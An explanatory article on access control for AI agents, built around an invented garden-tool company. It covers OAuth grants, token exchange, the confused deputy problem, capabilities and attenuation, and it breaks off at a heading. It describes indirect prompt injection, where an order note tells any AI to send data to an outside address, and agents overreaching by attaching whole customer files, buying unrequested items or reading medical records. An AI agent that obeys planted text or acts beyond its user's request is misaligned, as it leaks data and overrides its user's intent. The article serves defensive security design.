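# Identity and access management gaps for AI agents: unowned agents, inherited access, non-expiring keys and unchecked delegation

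## How access control works in organisations and what AI agents change

Identity and access management (IAM) is the set of rules and systems an organisation uses to decide who or what may access its data and services. It covers software as well as employees, because most programs in a company need data that other programs hold. AI agents, a recent addition, are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with limited human supervision. An agent can look up an order, write a file or send an email. To do so, it needs access to the systems involved, and organisations often provide that access through accounts and keys they created for people or older programs.

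Fernhill is an invented company that sells garden tools to shops and has sixty employees. Alice works in its finance department. Every Monday the managers want a page on the previous week's sales, so Alice has set up an AI agent, the reporting agent, to read the orders in the sales system, write the page and email it to them.

### From login to log entry

Before Alice had the agent, she wrote the report by hand. She opened the sales system and entered her user name, which is linked to her identity. Her identity is her entry in the company directory, which also lists her department and manager. The system then used a password and a code from her phone to check that she was Alice. This check is called authentication, and anything she presents for it is a credential. When she asked for last week's orders, the system separately checked whether she was allowed to see them. This is authorization,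 which decides what an authenticated party may do. Fernhill's rules let finance staff read orders but not change prices, so the system returned the orders. It also wrote a log entry with the time, the account and the operation.

Months later, an auditor who wants to know who read those orders has only that entry, which records the account used, not the person using it. If Alice had lent her password to a colleague, the entry would still show Alice's account.

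Programs log in by other means. The simplest is an API key, a fixed secret string that lets a program call a service and often never expires. An old export script at Fernhill has such a key in its configuration file. In *Back to the Future*, an article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo explain that an API key does not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can use it, and that it usually gives access to the whole service.

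A bearer token is also a credential that works for anyone who presents it, but it can carry an expiry time and a scope, the list of operations it permits. Some newer tokens require the sender to prove that it holds a secret key, so a stolen token doesn't work without the key.

Keys and tokens must be tied to an account. A service account belongs to software rather than a person, and several programs often share one. At Fernhill, the export script and the stock dashboard both log in as `svc-reports`. A workload identity belongs to a single running program, which usually proves it with short-lived credentials. The best-known framework for workload identities is SPIFFE, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes as a possible model for agents. Under SPIFFE, the infrastructure that runs a program confirms the program's identity and issues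 it a cryptographic identity document that expires soon and renews automatically, so nobody has to store a permanent secret. But the method depends on control of that infrastructure, so another company can't check a program's identity this way unless the two companies have arranged it.

### One OAuth grant, step by step

OAuth is the common standard for letting an application act on a user's account without the user's password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the standard, lists the problems with sharing the password instead. The application has to store the password, it gets far more access than it needs, and the user can revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other application that uses it.

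The standard separates four roles. Alice is the resource owner, the person who can grant access. The reporting agent is the client. The sales system is the resource server, which holds the data, and Fernhill's sign-in service is the authorization server, which issues tokens. The usual grant runs like this:

1. The agent's software generates a long random secret and computes a hash of it, a fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the secret. It sends Alice's browser to the sign-in service with the agent's identifier, the hash, a return address and the scope it wants, say `orders:read`.
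2. The sign-in service authenticates Alice and asks whether the reporting agent may read orders. Her password goes only to the sign-in service.
3. If she agrees, the service sends her browser back to the agent with an authorization code. The draft recommends that the code live for ten minutes at most.
4. The agent sends the code directly to the sign-in service, together with the original secret. The service hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash from step 1, so a thief who copied the code out of the browser cannot redeem it.
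5. The service returns an access token and, if its policy allows, a refresh token.
6. The agent attaches the access token to each request. The sales system checks that the token is valid and covers the operation, then returns the orders.

Access tokens are short-lived, but the refresh token lets the agent fetch new ones, with the same or a narrower scope, without asking Alice again. The authorization server's policy determines how long this can continue. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a policy that extends the refresh token as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days. Under that policy, an agent that runs daily would keep its access until somebody revoked it.

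When no user is involved, a program can use the client credentials grant, in which it authenticates as itself and receives a token for access that someone arranged beforehand. Fernhill's export script could use this grant instead of its old key.

OAuth is designed so that the authorization server applies the company's policies when it issues a token, and the resource server afterwards need only validate the token. Hardt and colleagues present this as a simplification, because a company does not have to keep its rules consistent across many servers. It also means that Alice's decision in step 2 covers every request in step 6. The scope `orders:read` does not restrict those requests to what the Monday report needs.

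### Agents and the servers that hold their tools

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), defines agents by their capacity to make decisions and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals. Agents work in a loop. The agent's software gives the language model an instruction and a list of tools. The model picks a tool and fills in its inputs, then the software runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or some stopping point.

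Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and services. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through this protocol. It may run on the user's machine or on the network. Suppose a Fernhill developer writes one for the sales system, with a tool that lists orders and another that looks up a customer. The reporting agent calls the MCP server, which then calls the sales system.

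The agent therefore needs access to the MCP server, and the MCP server needs separate access to the sales system. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification, covers the agent's access to the MCP server and makes authorization optional. A networked server that supports it acts as an OAuth resource server. It must refuse tokens meant for any other service and must not pass on the tokens it receives. A server that exchanges text directly with a program on the same machine should instead take its credentials from its environment, which in practice can mean an API key in a settings file.

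In late 2025, South found no complete standard for how an MCP server should log in to a system such as the sales system, and developers often built their own arrangements. If Fernhill's MCP server uses one key for all callers, the sales system cannot distinguish Alice's agent from anyone else's.

### Four ways to give an agent an identity

The quickest way is to let the agent use Alice's account, by giving it her password or running it on her laptop while she is logged in. This is called impersonation, because the sales system treats the agent as Alice. The agent also gets access to everything else she can reach, including payroll files that have nothing to do with sales. This is called inherited access, meaning permissions an agent has only because it runs under an account meant for someone or something else.

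Fernhill could instead run the agent under `svc-reports`, alongside the export script and the dashboard. The agent then inherits every permission those programs have needed over the years, and the log no longer identifies any person. A workload identity would separate the agent from the other programs, but it wouldn't show whom the agent is working for at a given moment. South adds that a traditional workload identity establishes what a program is, but that an agent's model and behaviour also matter.

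The remaining way is to give the agent its own identity. Microsoft sells one version of this in Entra, its directory product. An agent that an employee builds with Microsoft's Copilot Studio gets its own entry in the directory, which records the employee as its sponsor. The agent can use its own rights or rights that a user has delegated to it. Delegation means giving an agent part of one's authority while keeping both identities visible. In OAuth, the token names the user as the subject and the agent as the actor.

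Microsoft advises customers against using its ordinary application accounts for agents, because those accounts do not require a sponsor and their log entries do not identify the actor as an agent. Microsoft has a product to sell, but South, writing for a standards body, also wants delegation to replace impersonation. South worries that the vendors' products work poorly with one another.

The choice shows up in the log, and again on the day Alice resigns:

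| The agent runs under | Log entry when it reads the orders | When Alice leaves Fernhill |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's account | `alice` read orders | The agent loses access when IT closes her account, unless it also holds a separate key |
| Shared service account | `svc-reports` read orders | The agent carries on, and nothing in the directory links it to a person |
| Workload identity | `reporting-agent` read orders | The agent carries on until somebody shuts the program down |
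| Its own identity, with delegation | `reporting-agent` read orders for `alice` | IT can find the agent through its sponsor and revoke what she delegated |

### What an agent does that a script does not

Fernhill's developers can read the export script and know every query it will ever send, but nobody can know the reporting agent's queries in advance. If Alice asks it to "write up last week's sales and flag anything odd", the records it opens depend on the model, the data and what it found in the previous step. South contrasts this with older applications, where a button click or a completed form gives a clear and auditable sign of what the user wants. An agent may have to infer this from a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice with a spoken comment.

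This makes it hard to apply least privilege, the long-standing rule that an account should have only the access its task requires. Somebody has to know the task in detail to apply the rule. Booth and colleagues put to the public the open question of how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. If Alice grants too little access, the agent stops halfway. If she grants enough for every path it might take, most of the access is unnecessary at any given time. Agents also work too fast for her to approve each action. In South's example, a marketing analyst tells an agent to shift an advertising budget towards whatever gets the most clicks, and that one instruction leads to hundreds of calls within seconds.

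Agents' lifespans also differ. An agent may exist for only a few minutes, and an automated workflow may create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. Microsoft gives this as a reason why accounts for long-lived applications suit agents poorly. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes other agents that can keep working across several systems long after the user's initial interaction with them.

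Agents also start or call other agents. The reporting agent might pass its figures to a software supplier's charting agent, and the charting agent might then call a translation agent. Each hand-over raises the question of how much of Alice's authority passes to the next agent. Security engineers apply a principle called attenuation, under which authority may shrink but never grow as it passes from one party to the next.

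### The four gaps

In March 2026, after an AI agent at Meta exposed internal data to employees who weren't cleared to see it, the technology news site VentureBeat listed four gaps in how companies control agents. A journalist compiled the list, and the article goes on to match security vendors' products to it. The list is still usable, and each gap is easy to find at Fernhill.

Many companies keep no inventory of the AI agents they run. Suppose Ben, who works in sales, builds an agent during a free trial, connects it to the customer database and forgets about it. When he leaves the company, the agent still has access to the database, but it is unowned because no one is responsible for it. IT staff cannot switch it off because they do not know it exists.

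Credentials are static and do not expire. A developer copies the API key out of the export script to get the reporting agent running by Friday. The key is now in two files, and a contractor who sees either one can use it to read the sales data next week or in three years.

Once an agent has logged in, nothing checks whether its actions match its user's request. Suppose Alice asks an agent to email the managers a summary of the quarter, and it attaches the full customer list because it decides they would like the underlying data. Every check succeeds because the agent has permission to read customer records and send email. Task drift is the difference between what a logged-in agent does and what its user asked for.

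When agents delegate to one another, neither verifies the other. The charting agent receives a request that appears to come from Fernhill's reporting agent, but it has no proof of that and no way to tell whether Alice wanted the figures to leave the company. The reporting agent has no proof that it has reached the supplier's real charting agent either.

The list has no item for over-broad access, which NIST treats separately, although it makes each of these examples worse. Fisher and Galluzzo's main point is that such faults are mostly old. Shared credentials, long-lived keys and excessive permissions have troubled identity systems for decades, and the loss of static tokens had caused serious security incidents well before companies began giving them to agents. Tabata takes the same view of MCP, whose authorization problems have long been familiar from OAuth. *AI Agent Authentication and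 Authorization*, a draft from the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, accordingly builds on existing rules for workload identity and OAuth.

The argument is convincing for inventory and credentials. A directory entry or an expiring token does the same job for an agent as for a script, and Fernhill was careless with keys before it had any agents. The missing check of intent also predates agents, since an OAuth resource server never had to check what a request was for. That mattered less with a script, because a developer could read the code to see its purpose, which isn't possible with an agent. Fisher and Galluzzo themselves expect agents to make the problem of broad access worse, because an agent may try several routes to its goal, use tools that nobody expected it to use, or find a forgotten credential and use the access it grants.

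## Why valid access does not show that an action was wanted

Fernhill's sales system checks which account sent a request and whether that account may perform the operation. Neither check shows that anyone wanted the operation. This gap is much older than AI agents. The standard account of it is Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short article about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run.

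### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory named SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also modified the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

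The billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a license for that directory. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Every check passed because the customer was allowed to run the compiler and name an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler's having two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the staff who licensed it. The compiler had no way to indicate which source applied to a given write. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

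The obvious repairs do not work well. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but somebody with proper access might want output there too. If it refused only (SYSX)BILL, somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The staff added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but then found that some programs needed more than two. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became unsafe when the staff added the license, so nobody could have found the fault by reading that code alone.

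Hardy's example holds up as an argument, even though he describes the story as "nearly true", with inessential details changed, and by 1988 worked for a company with a product built on the remedy he recommends.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, help separate what went wrong at Tymshare from what went right. The first is least privilege, which they apply to programs as well as users. The second is complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and if it remembers an earlier result, it must update that result when someone's authority changes.

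Tymshare's system violated least privilege because the compiler needed to write only one file in SYSX but could write all of them. A license for (SYSX)STAT alone would have protected the billing records, but a customer could still have named (SYSX)STAT and destroyed the statistics. Hardy warns that any repair has to protect that file as well. Least privilege limits the damage a misled program can do but does not prevent the program from being misled.

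It is less clear whether the system satisfied complete mediation. The operating system checked the request to open (SYSX)BILL and correctly identified the compiler as the sender, but the check did not account for the customer having chosen the file.

### Inherited access as sets

*Proof-of-Continuity* puts the compiler's case in terms of sets. In *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a confused deputy occurs when a right is missing from the user's set, is present in the deputy's set, and the deputy exercises it as a consequence of the user's request. The same notation works for Fernhill. Let U be everything Alice may do, and let A be everything the reporting agent's role allows. Suppose the warehouse also uses the agent, so its role includes reading stock levels, which Alice may not do:

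- U = {`orders:read`, `payroll:read`, `invoices:pay`, `mail:send`}
- A = {`orders:read`, `stock:read`, `mail:send`}
- U ∩ A = {`orders:read`, `mail:send`}

When the agent works for Alice, it should have at most the permissions in both sets, U ∩ A. Alice cannot perform an operation outside U herself, and Fernhill never meant this agent to perform one outside A. The shared account `svc-reports` has its own permissions, which include access to customer records because the export script needs them.

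| Permission | Alice (U) | Agent's role (A) | Proper limit (U ∩ A) | Agent under Alice's account | Agent under `svc-reports` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `orders:read` | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `mail:send` | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `payroll:read` | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| `invoices:pay` | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| `stock:read` | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| `customers:read` | no | no | no | no | yes |

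The agent gains `payroll:read` and `invoices:pay` when it runs under Alice's account. Alice gains nothing, but an error in the Monday report can now lead to a payment.

The agent can't touch payroll or invoices when it runs under `svc-reports`, but its callers can gain access that their own accounts lack. It acts with all of the shared account's permissions, no matter who sends the request. Alice can now get stock levels and customer records by asking the agent, and so can anyone else who can send it a request. A warehouse trainee whose own account can only read stock levels can also get orders and customer records and use the company's outgoing mail.

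Giving the agent its own identity does not solve this by itself. If the agent uses all of A for every caller, Alice still obtains `stock:read` through it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work. If the agent answers, it is a confused deputy, even though it did what the user asked.

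The intersection would block that query. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) build a version of the rule into existing access systems. An agent may use a resource only if a user with access to it has delegated that authority, the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation, and the resource falls within what the user delegated. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) goes further and claims that the intersection rules out confused deputies by construction.

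The intersection rule can cover only what a program does on a caller's behalf. Applied to every operation, it would have stopped Tymshare's compiler from writing its own statistics, because customers had no right to write to (SYSX)STAT. Many services need some authority that their callers lack, such as the right to add entries to an audit log. Somebody still has to separate the operations done for the caller from the rest.

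The intersection is also only an upper limit. The Monday report needs to go to the managers, but `mail:send` allows mail to any recipient. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, traces how such restrictions are lost. A user allows an agent to send one approved summary to one person, and the written policy records both restrictions correctly. The software that issues the credential then reduces them to a general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly validates the credential, but has no way to refuse a different document or recipient.

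### Why an agent is harder to bound than a script

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which a developer fixes the sequence of actions, as in Fernhill's export script, from those in which a language model decides the sequence as the system runs. The more freedom the model has, the more opportunity an attacker has to redirect it. Zhou and Zhang identify three difficulties that arise even without an attack.

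The plan is incomplete when the user grants authority, as when Alice asks the agent to flag anything odd. The permissions a task needs also depend on how the agent chooses to do it. Zhou and Zhang compare a plan that processes approved records on the company's own machines with one that fetches a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. If both produce an acceptable report, the task doesn't require the outside disclosure, but a least-privilege calculation that starts from the outside-service plan will still treat all of that plan's permissions as necessary. They propose that the agent first look for an adequate plan within the permissions it already has, and ask for more only if it finds none. Sometimes there is no single minimum set of permissions, because one plan reads more sensitive data and another discloses more to outsiders.

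Text that the agent retrieves can also influence a decision that the text's author has no right to authorize. Suppose Alice allows the agent to send a report to the contact at a supplier. The agent can take the contact's name from the company directory, because Alice has already permitted sending the report to that person. A document that asks the agent to copy in somebody else proposes a new recipient, and its author has no right to approve one. The model receives both the name and the request as text. Restricting the format of the text does not help much. In one of the survey's examples, a workflow asks whether a draft is approved for release, and the source may answer only "yes" or "no". A "yes" can still send confidential data out of the company, so the workflow has to establish that the source had the right to give that answer.

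Finally, an approval can become outdated while the work continues. Saltzer and Schroeder had already noted that it is hard to revoke access to a file someone is using, because letting the person finish may expose the data and cutting them off may ruin the work. Agents make this harder. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that has permission to buy one item and whose request times out. The purchase may have gone through, so a second attempt could buy a second item. Ordinary software attaches the same identifier to both attempts so that the shop can recognise a repeat, but an agent may respond to the timeout by splitting the order or switching tools, and then the attempts no longer match. Revoking the agent's credential prevents new requests but doesn't cancel one that the shop has already received, and nobody can recall information that has reached its recipient. *Risks and Controls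 for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accordingly argues that in long-running work a change of permissions must interrupt the agents, because a check at the start is not enough.

### Three causes of drift that leave the same log entry

In the salary example, the agent did what the user asked, but the user had no right to it. In task drift, both the user and the agent have the right to take the action, but the user didn't ask for it.

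Suppose the agent uses delegation properly and has only U ∩ A. On Monday the log shows "`reporting-agent` read orders for `alice`" and then "`reporting-agent` sent mail for `alice`". On Wednesday somebody discovers that the mail contained the whole quarter's orders and went to an address outside Fernhill. At least three things could have happened.

A customer typed a sentence into the notes field of an order, telling any AI that read it to send the order list to a certain address. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Users sometimes do want an agent to follow instructions in outside text. For example, a user who asks for help with a recipe wants the agent to follow the recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F. Siu and colleagues therefore call something an attack only if the instruction came from a source that nobody authenticated and the resulting action does not serve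 the user's task.

This is the closest of the three to Tymshare's case, with the author of the note in the customer's place. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes, however, that the malicious request arrives inside a document or email instead of as an explicit call, and that the program acts on it only with some probability. The paper adds that authority is spread over people, services and other agents, whereas Tymshare had one machine.

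**Lost or misread instructions.** An agent can take an unwanted action without any attack. Alice might have told it in January to send order details to managers only. Software for long-running agents often condenses earlier text to make room for more, and the condensed version might have left out her restriction. Or she might have written "send it to the team", and the model took the team to include a supplier. Zhou and Zhang describe a related problem, in which a summary mixes factual observations with an approval, making it unclear what anyone approved. They list it as an open challenge and give no cases.

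An agent can overreach on its own, taking an extra step because it seems useful, even when its instruction is intact and no one has planted another. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a user asks a cooking assistant to find a recipe and order the ingredients, and the assistant also orders a skillet because the recipe recommends a brand of pan. In another, an assistant that was supposed to suggest recipes looks up the user's medical records to check for dietary restrictions. Siu and colleagues reserve the term "task drift" for cases like the skillet, where the work as a whole has moved beyond the task. They call the medical query "capability misuse" because a single action is out of place. Here, "drift" covers both.

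The causes need different remedies, since marking outside text as untrusted does not prevent overreach and keeping Alice's instructions intact does not stop an attacker. To tell the causes apart, an investigator would need the text in the model's context when it acted, including Alice's instruction in the form it had by then, and a way to establish which part of that text produced the action. Siu and colleagues regard this last step as an open research problem. The model's own explanation is not a reliable substitute, because it may be a rationalisation.

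The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. Buying the skillet counts as overreach because nobody told the agent to buy it, but the idea came from the recipe. If a pan manufacturer wrote the recipe with shopping agents in mind, the recipe is hard to distinguish from a planted instruction.

### Attaching authority to the request

Hardy's remedy is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object named in it. Tymshare's staff would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have given it another for the debugging output. The compiler would have used each one for the purpose it was given. A customer with no right to write to (SYSX)BILL would have had no capability for that file to give the compiler, and so could not have made the compiler write to it just by naming it.

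*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces the benefit to two properties. First, the program has to select the authority it uses for each access, whereas an ordinary system applies whatever authority the account has, which the paper calls ambient authority. Second, nobody can name a resource without also conveying the right to use it. An access list cannot provide this second property, because file names exist separately from the list of who may open the files. Selecting an authority is not enough if the program selects carelessly, which the paper compares to trying every key on the ring until the door opens.

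At Fernhill, Alice's request would carry a capability for last week's orders and another for sending mail to the managers' list. The agent would have no general right to send mail and no access to payroll. A note with instructions to send the orders elsewhere would contain an address but would not give the agent the right to send anything there. An OAuth token with the scope `orders:read` provides only part of this protection, since it does not identify particular orders, and an agent that finds several tokens in its settings can try each of them.

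Capabilities also help somewhat with stale approvals. Alice can hand over a forwarder instead of the capability itself. A forwarder is a small program that passes requests on until she switches it off. Miller and colleagues use this construction to rebut the common belief that nobody can revoke access in a capability system.

Someone still has to decide how narrow each capability should be. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) says that "passing a capability is easy" but narrowing one is not. The incomplete plan is a problem here too, because Alice doesn't know which records the agent will need, though researchers have built systems that try to derive the permissions from the task. There is also a practical obstacle, since a company like Fernhill would be adding capabilities to systems full of accounts and access lists. Hardy reports that when systems added capabilities to older mechanisms,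 the combined disadvantages sometimes outweighed the gains.

### Misuse of what the user rightly granted

How much do capabilities prevent? Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), answered this with proofs about a very small programming language. Each memory cell in it has an owner, and an attacker's code runs before or after trusted code. They call a program free of confused deputy attacks if, for every cell that the attacker wants to change, at least one of these conditions holds:

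1. The cell ends with the same value whatever the attacker's code does.
2. The attacker could have written the final value to the cell directly.

The attacker has no influence on the cell if the first condition holds, and doesn't need a deputy if the second holds. Tymshare's compiler fails the test under ordinary access control but passes with capabilities, because the attacker can never obtain a capability for the billing file.

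Other programs are open to attack even with capabilities. In one, trusted code reads a cell the attacker can write to and copies its value into a protected cell, which the attacker can't write to. The attacker never names the protected cell, and the trusted code already has every right it needs. In another, trusted code writes either 41 or 42 to a protected cell, depending on a true-or-false value the attacker controls. Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent every such attack if the trusted code can never obtain a capability for a protected cell that interests the attacker. They say this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

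The reporting agent resembles the copying program in that its job is to read text that customers can write and produce a report that they can't. A customer might add a note to an order saying that a refund is already settled and should be left out. If the agent leaves it out, the managers get a false figure, even though the agent used each capability for the purpose Alice had in mind. The agent can also overreach. If Alice supplies the customer file so that the agent can name the five largest buyers, the capability does not prevent it from attaching the whole file to the managers' email. Capabilities stop an agent from using authority that its user lacked or withheld, but not from misusing authority that the user gave it.

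Rajani and colleagues' method prevents all these attacks in their language. It labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it, including sources that affected which branch of the program ran, and it blocks low-trust values from protected cells. The programmer can exempt chosen steps from the rule because some influence is legitimate. For example, a customer who submits a longer program should get a larger bill.

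Language models make this much harder. A model takes in Alice's instruction and the customers' notes together, and Siu and colleagues say that tracing sources through it would require solving information-flow tracking for neural networks. A cautious system could label as untrusted everything the model writes after reading a note. That would block the Monday report unless somebody exempted it, and the exemption would also let the false refund figure through.

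None of this work measures how often agents with valid access take unwanted actions. Hardy describes one lost file, and a proof that an attack on a program is possible does not show that anyone has tried it. The surveys count only research. Siu and colleagues analysed 87 papers, and Kim and colleagues reviewed 128, which include 51 methods of attack. A security manager at Fernhill could not tell from those numbers whether the company's agents drift daily or once in ten years, or which of the three causes to deal with first.

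## What the protocols check when one agent hands work to another

When Alice uses one agent to reach data, the service holding the data deals with one program acting for one user. If that agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the service receives a request from a program Alice may never have heard of, and can judge it only by the information sent with it. The published standards define what that information can include, and so what the service can check. They don't show whether a particular company has turned those checks on.

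Suppose Alice asks a budgeting agent, agent A, how much Fernhill paid its warehouse staff in October. Agent A has no payroll tools, so it passes the question to agent B, which the personnel department runs to answer questions about pay. Agent B calls the payroll service. Alice's own account can already read the pay records she is asking about.

### Three ways to pass the request on

Alice signs in and grants agent A the scope `payroll:read`. Fernhill then has to decide what agent A sends to agent B, and what agent B sends to the payroll service.

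If the agents forward Alice's token, the payroll service can verify that Fernhill's sign-in service issued it for Alice, that it covers reading pay and that it has not expired. If it is a bearer token, the service cannot verify who sent it. Some tokens name the client that requested them, but this one would name agent A, although agent B sent it to the payroll service.

Forwarding a token also conflicts with its audience, the service that should accept it. Agent B should not accept a token meant for the payroll service, and the payroll service should refuse one meant for agent B. The same token works at both hops only if it lists both audiences or one recipient skips the audience check.

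Fernhill could instead use shared keys, one for agent B and another for the payroll service. Each receiver can verify only that the sender has the key. Agent B can put Alice's name in its request, but the payroll service cannot verify that the request is for her. So agent B alone must decide whether Alice may see the records, and if it wrongly allows it, agent B becomes a confused deputy.

The remaining option is token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define in the standard also known as RFC 8693. A program trades a token it has received for a new one that suits the next service:

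1. Agent A exchanges the token Alice granted it for one whose audience is agent B, and sends that token along with the question.
2. Agent B checks the token, then authenticates to the sign-in service. It presents the token it received, which identifies Alice, and a token of its own, which identifies agent B. It asks for `payroll:read` at the payroll service.
3. The sign-in service validates both tokens, applies Fernhill's policy and issues a new token.
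4. Agent B sends the new token to the payroll service with its request.

Decoded, the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://signin.fernhill.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "https://payroll.fernhill.example",
  "scope": "payroll:read",
  "exp": 1796029500,
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-b",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-a" }
  }
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the sign-in service, the subject (`sub`) is Alice and the audience (`aud`) is the payroll service. The expiry time (`exp`), given in seconds since the start of 1970, is 09:05 UTC that Monday. The outer `act` entry identifies agent B as the current actor, and the entry nested inside it identifies agent A as an earlier one.

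| What the receiver wants to know | Forwarded token | Shared key | Token exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B: is this for Alice? | Yes, if it ignores the audience | No | Yes |
| Agent B: did agent A send it? | No | Only that the sender has the key | Agent A obtained the token |
| Payroll service: is this for Alice? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Payroll service: did agent B send it? | No | Only that the sender has the key | Agent B obtained the token |
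| Payroll service: did agent A take part? | No | No | Yes, for the record only |
| Either: did Alice want this request? | No | No | No |

Evidence that an agent obtained a token does not prove that the agent sent the request, because a thief can also use an exchanged token unless it is tied to a secret key.

Token exchange doesn't guarantee the result in the last column either. The authorization server decides whether to issue a token that identifies both parties. If agent B presents the token it received but none of its own, the result is impersonation. The standard also lets a company accept exchanges from programs that do not authenticate, although Jones and colleagues warn that anyone with a stolen token could then exchange it for others. A token can include an optional entry, `may_act`, that names a party allowed to act for its subject. Without that entry, the authorization server needs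 its own rule about whether agent B may act for Alice.

### Why the payroll service must ignore agent A

Section 4.1 of the standard requires a service to base access decisions only on the token's top-level contents and the current actor. Earlier actors, listed in the nested entries, are "informational only". The payroll service can therefore grant or refuse the request because of Alice or agent B, but not because of agent A.

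This makes some sense. Agent A is not the program calling the payroll service, and a service that gave weight to every name in the chain might grant too much access because a trusted program appeared early on. But it also prevents the payroll service from enforcing a rule such as "no pay data for requests that began with an outside supplier's agent". The sign-in service would have to enforce that rule when it issues the token, and the standard leaves the sign-in service's policy to Fernhill.

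The history is also less reliable than it looks. Agents A and B do not sign their entries, so an auditor has to trust the sign-in service's record of who took part. An agent can appear twice in the chain if it exchanges the same token twice, perhaps to further limit what the token allows, so the number of entries may not match the number of hand-overs. The standard does not require the two tokens in an exchange to come from the same job, so Agent B could combine Alice's token with one of its own that it obtained while working for someone else.

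Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), who work at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase and two other companies, submitted *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* to the IETF as a proposal. They point out that every exchange along a path can be valid even though no standard covers the path as a whole. Their proposal gives each job one identifier, which stays the same through all its exchanges. In the stronger variants, each agent also signs a statement about its step that includes a fingerprint of the record so far. The sign-in service combines the signed statement with that record to compute the next fingerprint, so removing an agent from the chain later would cause a mismatch.

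A company can show each recipient the full delegation chain, part of it, or only the current actor. A service whose rules depend on the chain needs to see the relevant part, and it must not treat an agent's absence from a partial list as proof that the agent wasn't involved. The sign-in service also has to keep the signed statements, because an auditor can't prove who was involved without them.

### Authority that shrinks at each hop

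Attenuation extends the intersection U ∩ A from one agent to a chain. Let G₀ be everything Alice may do and G₁, G₂ and so on the grants made at each hop. The authority left after n hops is

Rₙ = G₀ ∩ G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

An agent's authority can never exceed that of the agent that handed it the work, whatever its own grant contains. In this example, a grant is a set of monthly pay records that the holder may read. Fernhill has 60 employees, 15 of them in the warehouse, and its payroll service holds one record per employee for each month from January to October.

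| Grant | What it covers | Records in the grant | Authority so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₀: Alice's own access | All staff, January to October | 600 | 600 |
| G₁: Alice to agent A | All staff, September and October | 120 | 120 |
| G₂: agent A to agent B | Warehouse staff, July to October | 60 | 30 |
| G₃: agent B's token for the payroll service | All staff, October | 60 | 15 |

Agent B ends up with only the 15 records needed to answer the question, although no single grant was that narrow. If the sign-in service checked only Alice's access and agent B's request, it would issue a token for 60 records, including 45 belonging to people outside the warehouse. Agent B's authority also ends at the earliest expiry time in the chain. If Alice's grant to agent A lasts until 17:00, agent A's grant to agent B until 12:00 and the final token until 09:05, agent B's authority ends at 09:05.

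Token exchange can implement this rule but does not require it. Jones and colleagues mention that the new token "might be" narrower than the old one, and they let each deployment decide what tokens mean and how the parties establish trust. Fernhill's scopes are also too coarse. `payroll:read` covers every row of the table, so that scope alone gives agent B all 600 records. Requesting several services makes this worse, because the token covers every requested scope at every requested service. If agent B asks for `read` and `correct` at both the payroll service and the staff directory, it requests four rights, even if it only needs to read pay and correct an address.

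Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an agent's access can widen during a session. When a client lacks a scope it needs, the specification recommends that it request a new token covering both the scopes it requested before and the ones it now needs. This spares the user repeated prompts, and the authorization server must still approve the request. But an agent that once needed permission to export pay records keeps that permission for later calls that only read them.

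### Narrowing a token without asking the sign-in service

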